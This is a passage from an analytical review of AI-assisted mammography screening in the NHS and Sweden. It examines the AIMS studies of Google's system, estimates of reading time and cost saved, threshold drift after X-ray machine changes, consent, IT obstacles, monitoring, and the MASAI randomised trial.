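Warren and colleagues' figures contain a possible sign of this. In the AI arm, the arbitrators cleared 24 women with screen-detected cancers. The AI had flagged 13 of these cancers, so only the first reader had flagged the other 11. The published percentages imply that there were about 17 screen-detected cancers that only the first reader had flagged, so the arbitrators dismissed roughly two-thirds of them. These cancers may have been faint, since the AI had missed them too, and 17 is a very small number. The AI arm as a whole also lost almost the same number of screen-detected cancers as the human arm (27 and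 26). But the experiment by Taib and colleagues is a reason to check for this effect in live use.

Accurate AI advice can improve reading. In the eye-tracking experiment *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support and spent more time looking at suspicious areas. But Gommers, one of the researchers, warned against relying too much on the AI. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, the team is now testing whether to show the AI's output immediately or only on request. Warren and colleagues' arbitrators looked at the mammograms before seeing any boxes, which may have helped them form their own opinion first.

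### Proposed remedies

Many of the changes Warren and colleagues propose concern the software. A version that used earlier mammograms would remove one of the arbitrators' two main complaints. It would probably produce fewer false alarms, but its effect on the overruled cancers is harder to predict, because the AI might also classify an area as harmless if it had not changed in three years.

If the AI stated the type of abnormality and gave each box a confidence value, arbitrators could see which flags deserved the most attention. The confidence values might help least with the hardest cancers. In a Dutch study covered in AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Sarah Verboom and colleagues found that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations the AI was unsure about.

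Training could include feedback on which flags turned out to be cancer. The arbitrators had 100 examples before they started, but it is rare for only the AI to flag an interval or next-round cancer, and nobody learns at the time whether dismissing a flag was right. A service would have to wait up to three years to find out and then tell the arbitrators who made the decision.

A higher threshold would give the arbitrators fewer and stronger flags but leave some cancers unflagged. As reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, Taib and colleagues instead want developers to put avoiding missed cancers first, because people can dismiss false alarms. But they also warn against adding more boxes, since median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no boxes to 34 seconds with four or more. Changing the threshold cannot reduce both missed cancers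 and the number of boxes, which would take a system better at telling cancer from healthy tissue.

Warren and colleagues also suggest bypassing arbitration when the AI gives a very high score, sending the woman straight to the clinic. This would catch an overruled cancer only if its score was very high, and many of the overruled cancers were probably faint. It would also remove a human check for women whom the first reader had cleared.

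They also suggest offering some women an earlier follow-up or a different kind of scan. The dismissed AI flags provide some support for this. Leaving aside screen-detected cancers, about 3.4% of the women whose flags the arbitrators dismissed had an interval or next-round cancer, compared with 0.8% of all women in the study. That is about four times the average risk, even though the AI had often marked the wrong place. An ultrasound scan or a mammogram after one year might find some of these cancers without the arbitrators having to see them on the original images. But about 29 in every 30 of these women would have no cancer to find.

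## Estimates of reading time saved

In the reader study, using the AI as the second reader led to about the same number of cancers detected after arbitration as using a human. The main benefit to the NHS would therefore be saved staff time. Both AIMS papers estimate the saving by counting readings and arbitrations, then converting the arbitrations into readings with a ratio from a 2005 study.

### The 32.1% estimate

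Kelly and colleagues calculated how many reads the five services would have needed if the AI had replaced one of the two original readers. A read is one person's assessment of one woman's mammograms. They counted each arbitration as five reads.

| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reads before arbitration | 249,916 | 133,943 |
| Arbitrations | 7,740 | 12,408 |
| Arbitrations, at five reads each | 38,700 | 62,040 |
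| Total | 288,616 | 195,983 |

The total falls by 92,633 reads, or 32.1%. The AI saves one read for each of the 115,973 women whose images it could assess. Judging by the figures, the images of another 8,985 women still need two human readers, so reads before arbitration fall by 46.4% rather than half. The 4,668 extra arbitrations offset a fifth of the reads saved.

In Imperial's announcement, O'Hare described this as a cut of almost a third in "the amount of time taken to read a scan". However, the saving comes from having fewer second readings. The first reader would still read every woman's scan, and each reading would take as long as before.

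### How long an arbitration takes

The factor of five comes from the 2005 NHS study by Khoo, Taylor and Given-Wilson of older detection software. In that study, an arbitration took 132 seconds on average and a radiologist's single read took 25, a ratio of 5.3. The table below shows the saving at other ratios, for the five services together and for the two London centres in the reader study. The figures for the London centres exclude women the AI could not assess.

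| Reads per arbitration | Five services | Centre 1 (arbitrates disagreements) | Centre 2 (arbitrates all proposed recalls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 43% | 43% |
| 5 | 32% | 33% | 34% |
| 10 | 21% | 19% | 24% |
| 20 | 6% | −4% | 12% |
| Saving disappears at | 24.8 | 18.2 | 39.8 |

A ratio of 25 is unlikely, but ten is plausible because arbitration usually involves at least two people. Both AIMS papers treat five reads as the total for everyone involved. If the 132 seconds was instead the length of a discussion between two people, each arbitration would take as much total time as about ten reads, and the saving would fall to about a fifth.

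Other evidence suggests a lower ratio, because single reads now seem to take longer than 25 seconds. *Every second counts* (Bristow, Potterton and Lunt, 2011) reported that 11 readers at the Gateshead screening unit took an average of 40 seconds for a digital mammogram and 35 for film. *How Long Does It Take to Read a Mammogram?* (Partridge, Darker and colleagues, 2024) reported that three-dimensional mammograms took about two minutes, twice as long as standard ones. If a read takes a minute and an arbitration still takes 132 seconds, the ratio is just over two, though arbitrations may have become slower too.

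The best recent timings come from the Scottish study of Mia, in which de Vries and colleagues recorded how long staff spent reviewing the 1,345 women flagged only by the AI. The review took 30 seconds or less in 63% of cases and between 30 and 60 seconds in another 27%. They give 59 seconds as the average for a routine read. Reviewers spent longer on the difficult cases, recalling 18% of the women whose review took more than a minute but under 1% of those whose review took up to 30 seconds. Many of the extra arbitrations with Google's system would also be for women flagged only by the AI, so they may be quicker than the average arbitration in 2005.

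The estimated saving depended heavily on how many people took part in each review, which in Scotland was two or three. De Vries and colleagues' main workflow used Mia as the second reader only when it and the first reader both cleared a woman, and added a human review when only Mia recommended recall. They estimated that this would cut the number of human reads by 31% with one arbitrator, 25% with two and 19% with three. These figures exclude the women whose images Mia could not read, about one in ten, so the saving across a whole service would be slightly smaller.

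The time saved is small. At 25 seconds each, the 92,633 reads saved in Kelly and colleagues' calculation would take about 640 hours. For the 2.15 million women screened in England in 2024/25, the saving would be about 11,000 hours a year, or seven full-time posts of 1,600 hours. With 59-second reads and the same ratio of five, it would be about 16 posts. These figures count only time spent looking at images, and a service might also save on paperwork and on hiring outside readers. Even so, 7 to 16 posts are few compared with the UK's shortfall of 2,313 consultant radiologists. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists warned that AI-assisted screening would not remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

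### The reader study's 36% and 44%

Warren and colleagues also counted each arbitration as five reads, but reported larger savings: 36% at centre 1, 44% at centre 2 and 40% overall. Applying that factor to their own counts gives only 33%, 34% and 34%.

| | Centre 1, human arm | Centre 1, AI arm | Centre 2, human arm | Centre 2, AI arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads before arbitration | 46,038 | 23,019 | 45,166 | 22,583 |
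| Arbitrations | 891 | 2,158 | 2,558 | 3,125 |
| Total, at five reads per arbitration | 50,493 | 33,809 | 57,956 | 38,208 |

The difference seems to come from the denominator. The AI saves 16,684 reads at centre 1, which is 33% of the human arm's total but 36% of its reads before arbitration. At centre 2 it saves 19,748, which is 34% of the total and 44% of the reads before arbitration. Dividing by reads before arbitration also gives the overall figure of 40%. Warren and colleagues therefore appear to have subtracted the extra arbitration work from the saving but left the human arm's arbitrations out of the denominator. This inflates the result most at centre 2, which already arbitrated many cases.

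Warren and colleagues present these percentages as accounting for the 4,354 women whom the AI could not assess, but the calculation matches the published figures only if those women are left out. If they are given two human reads in both arms, the overall saving falls to about 31%, almost the same as Kelly and colleagues' 32.1%. The two estimates are not independent, since they very probably draw on some of the same women and use the same factor of five. Xi and Golden, writing for Google, quoted the 36–44% range, not the 32%.

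Arbitrations rose by 142% at centre 1 and by 22% at centre 2. Centre 2 already arbitrated every woman whom the first reader wanted to recall, so the number there could rise only if the AI flagged more of the other women than the human second reader had. At centre 1, a case also went to arbitration whenever the first reader wanted a recall and the AI did not. Part of the gap in percentages arises because centre 1 started with far fewer arbitrations. The number rose by 1,267 there and by 567 at centre 2.

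### Whose time the AI saves

Adding reads and arbitrations together assumes that anyone who does one can do the other. Kelly and colleagues point out that some services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate. At such a service, the AI could save radiographers' time but create more work for radiologists, who are harder to recruit.

Suppose that at centre 1 radiologists did all the first reads and arbitrations, and radiographers did all the second reads. (The real division of work may be quite different.) The AI would remove all 23,019 of the radiographers' reads. The radiologists' work would rise by 23%, from the equivalent of 27,474 reads to 33,809, even though the total work would fall by a third. If the radiographers instead did the first reads, and the radiologists did the second reads and arbitrations, the radiologists' work would fall by 61%.

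These cases differ more in salary costs than in reading time. A recent economic model uses average salaries of £113,962 for a radiologist and £45,600 for a radiographer. If both work the same hours, the 33% time saving in the first case equals a salary saving of about 8%.

In Imperial's announcement, Deborah Cunningham, a consultant radiologist and one of the researchers, said that the time saved would free radiologists for hands-on work such as needle biopsies. The AI could free radiologists' time where it replaces their reads, but not where it mainly replaces reads by radiographers. Arbitration in pairs is also harder to schedule, because two people have to be available at once.

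### Eighteen minutes and two days

In the live test in London, the median time from a woman's screen to the completed AI read was 17.7 minutes, compared with 2.08 days to the first human read. Both figures include any wait before the read, but they are easy to mistake for the time spent reading. O'Hare wrote that 17.7 minutes was the average time "for AI to complete a read" and called it "a significant time saving". Manthorpe repeated the comparison for Sky News under the heading "Scans read faster by AI than human" and attributed the phrase about time saving to the researchers.

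Both figures include waiting time as well as reading time. A 59-second read is about one three-thousandth of the human readers' two days, so nearly all of that time was waiting. The AI's 17.7 minutes included finding the new images, removing the woman's identifying details and sending the images to Google's cloud system. Xi and Golden correctly described the measurement as the time from a completed screen to a completed AI read.

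A fast AI reading would not by itself give a woman her result sooner, because the first human reader would still have to look at her images. The AI might remove the wait for the second reader, but the published comparison covers only the first reader. Women whose cases went to arbitration because of the AI could wait longer than they do now.

### Costs beyond reading

Neither AIMS paper includes a full cost analysis. Kelly and colleagues could not measure the AI's effect on assessment clinics, scans and biopsies. They say this would require a study in which the AI influences care. The estimates of reading time also leave out the cost of the software, its connection to NHS systems, staff training and the continuous monitoring that Kelly and colleagues consider necessary. Small changes in recalls could affect costs more than the seconds saved on reading, since a biopsy costs the NHS at least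 £373.

That price comes from *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (2026), in which Hill and Roadevin modelled the lifetime costs and health of women invited to NHS screening from the age of 50. They measured health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health.

| Who reads the mammograms | Change in cost per woman invited | QALYs gained per woman | Breast cancer deaths per 100,000 women |
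|---|---|---|---|
| Two people (current practice) | – | – | 1,545 |
| One person and AI | −£31 | 0.00019 | 1,506 |
| AI alone | −£160 | 0.00009 | 1,535 |
| Two people and AI | +£73 | 0.00023 | 1,491 |

Replacing one reader with AI saved money and added less than two hours of full health per woman. AI alone had the best overall result at Hill and Roadevin's threshold of £20,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), because it saved the most money. Its effect on health could have been positive or negative (the confidence interval ran from −0.00077 to 0.00094 QALYs). Adding AI to two human readers prevented the most deaths but cost about £317,000 per QALY gained, far above the threshold.

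These results do not apply directly to Google's system. Hill and Roadevin took the AI's accuracy from a Swedish trial of Lunit's software and its licence fee from a different product, because Lunit's price was not public. They also assumed the AI would not change the rate of overdiagnosis. In their model, one person with AI found nearly 5% more cancers through screening than two people. In the AIMS reader study, the gain after arbitration was under 3% and could have been due to chance.

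The financial saving depends even more on the cost of a human read. Hill and Roadevin used £25.11 per read, compared with £5.91 per screen for the AI (£2.02 for the licence and £3.89 for IT, governance and staff). They based the reading cost on salaries, staff mix, workload and arbitration. But £25.11 would pay for about 21 minutes of a radiologist's time at the average salary they give, assuming 1,600 working hours a year. Dividing the whole salary by 4,500 reads a year gives a similar cost per read, although radiologists who read mammograms also do other work.

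A 59-second read would cost little more than £1 in salary. The full cost must be higher, since readers also need time for administration, training and arbitration, and employers pay more than the salary. But if a read costs less than £5.91, the AI costs more than the reading it replaces. Hill and Roadevin found that replacing a reader remained cost-effective when they doubled the AI's costs. That is reassuring about the software's price, but it doesn't establish how much the NHS would save by removing a read.

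Hill and Roadevin estimate that AI alone would save £26 million a year, compared with the £199 million spent on the screening programme in 2024/25. They estimate that one reader with AI would save about £5 million, or 2.5% of that spending. They advise caution about the annual figure because they scaled it up from women entering the programme at 50 and did not model all the age groups being screened at once.

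## The live test at 12 London sites

In the first weeks of a live test at 12 London screening sites in the winter of 2023–24, the AI flagged more than 11% of women, compared with 6.5% in past records. This casts doubt on the estimates of time and money saved, which assume that the AI would flag about the same share of women today as it did in old mammograms.

### How the silent test worked

The sites belonged to the South West London and West of London services. ISRCTN's *Can we use an artificial intelligence system to improve the quality* (2022), the test's entry in the register of clinical studies, describes the set-up as "silent", because the AI's results could not influence anyone's care. The main measures were technical: how long the AI took, how often it failed, and whether it correctly excluded the cases it could not read. Accuracy was a secondary measure, and the team did not plan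 a study large enough to settle it. (The entry lists 11 sites, one fewer than the published paper.)

West of London took part from 27 November 2023 to 19 January 2024, and South West London from 4 December to 9 February. The AI processed 9,266 of the 10,878 cases. The Royal Surrey trust supplied a relay computer called SmartBox, which was installed locally and checked the national screening software for new clinic lists. SmartBox fetched the mammograms and some clinical details, replaced each woman's identifying details with a code, and sent the images to the AI in Google's cloud.

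Kelly and colleagues followed the women for three months, long enough for the clinic to confirm cancers in those it had recalled. They could therefore count only cancers found through the screening visit. If the AI flagged a cancer that the NHS readers had missed, the researchers counted it as a false alarm.

Hiding the AI's results had an ethical drawback, because nobody acted when only the AI flagged a woman. Reviewing those flags would have found about nine cancers among the London women if it had found them at the same rate as in the Scottish study of Mia. But Mia is a different system, and a review would have let software untested in live use affect patients. The large number of flags in the first weeks suggests that the team was right to be cautious.

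### Consent and patient data

The team let women opt out instead of asking each one for consent. Imperial College London's *Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Study (AIMS)* (2022), the information leaflet for women attending the sites, explained that the study would use their images unless they opted out by phone or online, before the visit or up to three months after it. The study also left out anyone who had registered for the NHS's national data opt-out.

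Section 251 of the NHS Act 2006 allows some uses of confidential patient information without consent. The Health Research Authority approved this use on the recommendation of the Confidentiality Advisory Group, an independent panel of professionals and members of the public. Kelly and colleagues chose the opt-out design so that the sample would resemble the women who normally attend. Requiring signed consent from thousands of women would probably have left many of them out.

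Forty-three women opted out, or about four in every 1,000. The rate was similar in the Scottish study, where 93 of 17,421 women opted out. Few women seem to have objected strongly, but some may not have read the leaflet or realised they had a choice.

The public documents are imprecise in places. The leaflet first refers to "anonymised scans" but later explains that the images were pseudonymised, which is weaker protection. Nobody can trace anonymous data back to a person, but the hospital could link each AI result to the woman's hospital number, and had to, in order to compare it with the readers' decisions. The register entry says the team would collect data "with patient consent", although women only had the chance to opt out.

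According to the leaflet, only the hospital's research team could see the AI's result for an identifiable woman. Google did not store the images or results, and it lost access to them once the AI had returned its answer. The leaflet also says that Google would use de-identified data for the study's analysis. Imperial and the two hospital trusts were jointly responsible for the data, and Imperial was to keep personal data for ten years after the study.

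### Two thresholds in two months

The team set the first thresholds using past records, mostly from 2016. After about two weeks, it checked how many women the AI was flagging. At both services, the rate was far over the agreed limit of two percentage points above the first reader's recall rate, so the team raised the thresholds.

| | Women | AI's recall rate | First reader's recall rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
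| Service 1, first threshold | 1,358 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 7.5 points |
| Service 1, second threshold | 1,862 | 6.7% | 4.7% | 2.0 points |
| Service 2, first threshold | 2,320 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 7.0 points |
| Service 2, second threshold | 3,726 | 10.0% | 4.7% | 5.3 points |

Service 1 was exactly at the limit, partly because its first readers recalled more women in the second period. If their recall rate had stayed at 3.8%, the AI's would have been 2.9 percentage points higher. The change in the readers' rate may have been due to chance, because there were so few women.

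Service 2 missed the limit by more than three points. If the later women's scores had resembled those of the earlier women, a threshold that met the limit on the early data would have kept the AI's recall rate to about 7.3%. The actual rate was 10.0%, and chance probably does not explain all of the difference. The scores seem to have shifted again between the two periods, or the first weeks were a poor guide to the later ones. Kelly and colleagues report large variations from week to week.

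The recall rates also affect the 32% estimate of reading time saved. Suppose the AI had flagged 10% of women at all five services, as it did at service 2 after the adjustment. If each additional flag led to an arbitration equivalent to five reads, the saving would fall to about 25%.

Google and Imperial described these results differently. Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* acknowledged that the AI "continued to have a higher recall rate". Xi and Golden, writing for Google, gave no recall rates for the live test. They wrote that the test had "successfully identified" a shift between old and new data and concluded that AI needs careful local calibration. Finding the problem before the AI could affect patients was useful, but the adjustment had fixed it at only one of the two services.

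### Why the AI flagged more women

Kelly and colleagues call the problem a *distribution shift*, meaning that the new mammograms, or the women and readers, differed from those the team had used to choose the thresholds. The AI had not changed, and it still ranked women about as well as before. Its area under the curve for individual breasts was 0.98 in both the old and new data, though the new figure came from only 73 women with cancer.

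An AI can rank women as well as it did before and still flag too many of them. If a new X-ray machine added 0.10 to every score, women with cancer would score higher than women without it just as often, so the area under the curve would stay the same. But with a threshold of 0.60, the AI would also flag every woman who would otherwise have scored between 0.50 and 0.60. Raising the threshold to 0.70 would restore the original result.

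The correction works less well if only some women are screened on the new machine. A woman with cancer who scores 0.65 on an old machine would be flagged at the old threshold but missed at the new one. The overall recall rate could look normal even if the AI flagged too many women on one machine and too few on the other.

#### Newer machines

The best evidence for a cause comes from the past records. The AI flagged 10.9% of the 4,692 women screened on the Hologic Selenia Dimensions (confidence interval 10.0% to 11.8%) and 6.3% of the 77,840 screened on its predecessor, the Lorad Selenia (6.1% to 6.4%). If the London services had replaced all their older machines by 2023, this difference could explain most of the rise. The comparison is imperfect because thresholds differed between services and the newer machines may have been concentrated in a few of them.

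Kelly and colleagues write that changes in machine type doubled the recall rate, although the rise between these two models was 73%. Only the AI's recall recommendations increased, and nobody acted on them. Manthorpe wrote in his Sky News report that recall rates "for patients" doubled when radiologists changed their machine, which could wrongly suggest that twice as many women went back to the clinic.

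#### Readers and cases

Kelly and colleagues also found that the human readers had become more specific since 2016, recalling fewer healthy women, especially at service 2. Because the limit depended on the first reader's recall rate, this widened the gap without any change in the AI, but it does not explain why the AI's own recall rate rose.

Kelly and colleagues also mention that cancer was more common in the second period than in the first. This can have had only a small effect on recalls, because fewer than one woman in 100 had cancer. More cancers should also have meant more flags, but the AI's rate fell.

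The share of women attending their first screen could matter more for the comparison with human readers, because first readers flag these women far more often than others, while the AI flags both groups at similar rates. At the rates in the past records, a ten-point rise in that share would raise the readers' recall rate by about 0.7 percentage points and the AI's by less than 0.1. A change in which women attended that month could therefore be enough to move the AI closer to the limit or further from it.

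Much of the excess in women flagged by the AI came from tuning it on old images. Kelly and colleagues put the gap between the tuning data and the live test at eight years. Old records show which women later developed cancer, but that information isn't needed to count how many women the AI flags. Running the AI on a few thousand recent mammograms beforehand would probably have revealed most of the excess, and a silent first period serves much the same purpose.

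### Similar shifts in other systems

Other companies' systems have had the same problem. Researchers tested Mia on 55,916 past screens from Aberdeen, taken between 2016 and 2019 on five Hologic Selenia Dimensions machines. At its developer's standard threshold, Mia flagged 47.7% of the women. A threshold chosen for the service lowered that rate, but the researchers then noticed that the rate jumped on four of the machines at different dates.

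Each jump coincided with an upgrade to the X-ray machine's software. Mia flagged 8% to 13% of women a month before the upgrade and 24% to 39% afterwards. First readers' recall rates barely changed, so any difference in the images evidently had little effect on human readers. With separate thresholds for the two software versions, Mia flagged 13.0% of women overall, still more than twice the first readers' 5.4%.

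In 2023, de Vries and colleagues tested a later version of Mia live at the same service. Changes to the machines' hardware and software were paused during the seven-month study, which would hardly be possible in a permanent service. Mia's developer had recommended recalibrating the system before the start, but time and governance constraints prevented this. The team used thresholds from the older data, and Mia flagged 14.6% of women, slightly more than the earlier 13.0%. De Vries and colleagues think the increase could reflect normal variation or a software change on the machines before the study began.

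In the Swiss study of iCAD's own software, which scores each woman from 0 to 100, Blum and colleagues found that scores differed between machines. The median was 10 on the Siemens model, 8 on the GE model and 3 on the Philips model. Among women with screen-detected cancer, the medians were 75, 74 and 28. The gap between machines remained after the researchers allowed for age, breast density and other differences between the women.

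A score of 28 could therefore be typical of cancer on one machine and unremarkable on another. The screening programme and its radiologists did not know this until the researchers analysed the data. Blum and colleagues warn that a radiologist who sees the scores could wrongly dismiss a suspicious area because its score is low. Google's system avoids that mistake by hiding its scores from arbitrators.

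The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled six studies that reported recall rates with and without AI. Recall rose with AI in some studies and fell in others. According to the review, the direction seems to depend on the threshold and the arbitration rules, not on the algorithm. The London test suggests that the recall rate at a given threshold may also change after a service buys new machines.

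Developers also update the AI itself. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes regular updates to approved products and cites a study in which the newer of two successive versions was more sensitive than human readers. Even an update that improves accuracy could change how many women the AI flags, so a service would need to recheck its threshold.

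### Monitoring after deployment

Recall rates are easy to monitor because every woman counts towards them as soon as the AI has read her images, but small samples make them noisy. Service 1 contributed about 400 women a week. If the AI's true recall rate there was 6.7%, chance alone would often produce weekly figures from about 4% to 9%. A doubling of the rate would show up quickly, but a rise of one percentage point could take months to confirm.

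Sensitivity is much harder to monitor. The two services found only 73 cancers during the test, 23 of them at service 1. Suppose the AI's sensitivity for screen-detected cancers fell from the 91% measured on past records to 80%. At service 1, the expected number of missed cancers would rise from two to between four and five, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Across both services, it would rise from about six to about 15. That would be a clearer warning, but it would come only after two months of screening and up to three months of follow-up. During that time, the AI would continue to read other women's mammograms.

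The cancers that everyone missed take even longer to appear. Kelly and colleagues used a 39-month period in their main comparison, and for the last women in the London test that period will end in May 2027. A screening service that waited for such results would be judging the AI on images more than three years old, which may have come from machines the service no longer used.

Replacing the second reader with AI would also make it harder to notice cancers that the AI misses. In the silent test, two people still read every woman's images, so the NHS could find those cancers. In real use, if the first reader and the AI both missed a cancer, the NHS would find out only when the woman developed symptoms or came to her next screen. Such misses could lower the number of cancers found, but that number also varies naturally with the women who attend.

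Kelly and colleagues suggest tracking several measures over different periods, with rolling windows that combine recent weeks to give larger samples. They want independent systems to monitor performance in real time, and central oversight of fairness because individual services would have too few cancers to assess it alone. De Vries and colleagues suggest testing the AI with realistic breast phantoms, which are objects that imitate breast tissue in an X-ray. A service could image the same phantom before and after a machine upgrade to separate the effect of the upgrade from changes in the women attending. Phantoms would not show how the AI performs across the variety of real breasts.

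Monitoring also needs rules about who may act on the results. In London, the team could change the thresholds quickly because no patient's care depended on them. In routine use, the same change would affect which women the arbitrators considered for recall. Kelly and colleagues propose that regulators use predetermined change control plans, which set out in advance what a developer may change and how it must test the change. They expect threshold adjustments to be enough for moderate shifts, but think large changes in how machines produce images may require retraining the AI.

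The NHS does not yet have such a monitoring system for a national rollout. EDITH aims to develop one and will also record how often the AI fails, according to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025). Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their test should ideally have lasted longer than eight weeks, and that nobody yet knows how often a service should update its threshold.

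### Paper worksheets, old software and human readers

Alongside the live test, the team studied how screening services work. It mapped the process and held workshops with two services, then interviewed seven radiologists from others. Eight of the nine services relied on paper to manage mammogram reading. A worksheet for each woman showed staff which step came next, such as a second reading or arbitration. Staff also valued the paper as a final check that the right result went to the right woman.

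The mammograms were digital and the AI read thousands of them, so Manthorpe was mistaken in reporting that most radiologists were "still using paper scans which the AI can't read". The difficulty is with the paper worksheets used to record readers' opinions and send cases to arbitration. Software cannot fill in or move a worksheet, so someone would have to do that for it, or the service would have to replace the paper. Kelly and colleagues expect full digitisation to take extensive investment and effort.

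Another obstacle was the National Breast Screening System (NBSS), the software that records screening results. At the time of the research, it could not automatically take in a result from an AI, and it required the recall reasons that Google's system does not give. SmartBox could read clinic lists from NBSS, which was enough for a silent test. In real use, staff might have to type in the AI's result for every woman, which would use up some of the time saved.

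Kelly and colleagues say that both the software and the national rule requiring two human readers would have to change before the AI could replace one of them. Services would also need to keep second readers available in case of technical failures. Each service has some freedom over its reading practices, equipment and staffing, and the resulting differences add to the work.

In the Scottish study, the images of 4,992 women, 29% of those eligible, never reached Mia because an old coding error ended the mammographer's session after 30 minutes of inactivity. Nobody had anticipated the fault, but it did not affect the women's care because they still had two human readers. If a service had come to rely on AI to replace the second reader, the same fault would have left nearly three in ten women waiting for a human second reader, and the service might no longer have had one.

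### What has changed since the test

The NHS is replacing NBSS. NHS England's *Digital breast screening* describes the systems that screening offices use as "no longer fit for purpose". NHS England aims to replace them by 2028 with services that should reduce paper and make data easier to share. One will let radiologists review cases, record their opinions and manage arbitration, which many screening services now track on worksheets. NHS England planned to pilot it in 2026.

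Cohort manager, which helps select the women to invite, was the first part of the new system to launch. NHS England's *Roadmap* (2026) listed it as recently completed in January. The old systems will keep running alongside the new ones until every office has moved. NHS England's description of the image-reading service does not mention AI, so the new system may remove much of the paper but may not let an AI record its result.

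A separate project should make it easier to connect AI to hospitals for research. In September 2025, the UK government announced nearly £6 million for AIR-SP, a shared cloud platform that will hold several AI tools and connect securely to NHS trusts (*AI to be trialled at unprecedented scale across NHS screening*). Until now, each trust has needed its own temporary set-up, costing up to £3.5 million per study. The government expects the platform to save £2 million to £3 million on each multi-site study and to be ready for research in 2027.

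EDITH is due to be the first trial to use AIR-SP. It had begun recruiting by 4 December 2026, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). With the platform, future trials may not have to install a relay like SmartBox at every hospital, but each service will still need thresholds that suit its own machines.

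## Randomised trials and routine use in other countries

In the Google studies, clinics never followed up women whom only the AI had flagged, and two human readers could still catch any cancer the AI missed. In a trial in live care, the clinic examines these extra women straight away, and a woman whom the new process wrongly clears goes home with a cancer that may later appear as an interval cancer. If the trial also allocates women at random, both groups should start with about the same number of cancers, so any later difference probably comes from how radiologists read the images.

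The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which searched for studies published up to the end of 2025, relies on a single randomised trial of this kind, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in southern Sweden.

### How MASAI sorted the mammograms

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that 106,106 women came for screening in Malmö, Lund, Landskrona and Trelleborg between April 2021 and December 2022, and that 172 opted out of the trial. Once a woman's images were ready, a computer assigned her at random to AI-supported reading or to ordinary double reading. She didn't know which group she was in, but the radiologists did. They rolled a dice before each session to decide which group's images to read.

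The AI was Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. It gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists were told to display only after looking at the unmarked images. They were also told to recall women in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In either group, a radiologist could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists.

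The radiologists could see the risk score from the start, and the researchers wanted it to influence them. Radiologists should recall fewer healthy women if they know that cancer is rare in a batch of images, and look harder if they know that it is common. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias".

ScreenPoint had calibrated the scores so that each would apply to about a tenth of examinations, but only 7.2% scored 10. Google's system showed a similar but larger shift in London. Here, the shift reduced the radiologists' work because fewer women than planned needed two readers.

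### More cancers and fewer readings

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026), after two years of follow-up. The table combines this result with the earlier findings. The counts of interval cancers are calculated from the published rates.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
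|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, an increase of 29% (confidence interval 9% to 51%). It also led to 83 more recalls, so there were only seven more false alarms. The data are compatible with anything from 9% fewer false alarms to 11% more.

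Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings with AI. The published totals are consistent with counting each consensus meeting as two readings. If each meeting counted as five readings, as both AIMS papers count arbitrations, the saving would still be about 42%, because the number of meetings hardly changed (2,023 with AI and 1,958 without). In the AIMS reader study, by contrast, replacing the second reader with AI raised the number of arbitrations by half.

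The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the top 1% of the software's scores, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms.

The benefit seemed to grow during the trial. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. Subtracting those women from the final totals gives about 7.2 and 4.6 per 1,000 for the rest. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had learned to work with the AI and to trust it more. That could explain the rise in the AI group but not the fall in the other group, for which chance is the simplest explanation. The same radiologists read for both groups, so another possibility is that they had got used to the AI and read less well without it.

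### Interval cancers and the extra diagnoses

MASAI mainly tested whether the rate of interval cancers would rise when most women had only one human reader. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from a 35% fall to an 18% rise (ratios of 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end was just within the 20% rise that the researchers had set as the limit. This is good evidence that AI-supported reading did not make interval cancers much more common, but weak evidence that it prevented any.

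The interval cancers in the AI group also looked somewhat less dangerous. Of these, 75 were invasive, compared with 89 in the other group, and 38 were larger than two centimetres or more advanced, compared with 48. Gommers and colleagues describe these differences but do not claim that they are statistically significant.

The extra cancers found at screening far outnumber the interval cancers avoided. Screen-detected and interval cancers together total about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Because of randomisation, the groups should have started with similar numbers of cancers, and chance would rarely produce a gap of 65. Most of the surplus must therefore be cancers that ordinary reading would have missed and that would have been found at the next screen, later still, or never. The trial cannot yet distinguish between these possibilities. If the AI mainly brought diagnoses forward,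 the next screening round should find fewer cancers in the AI group.

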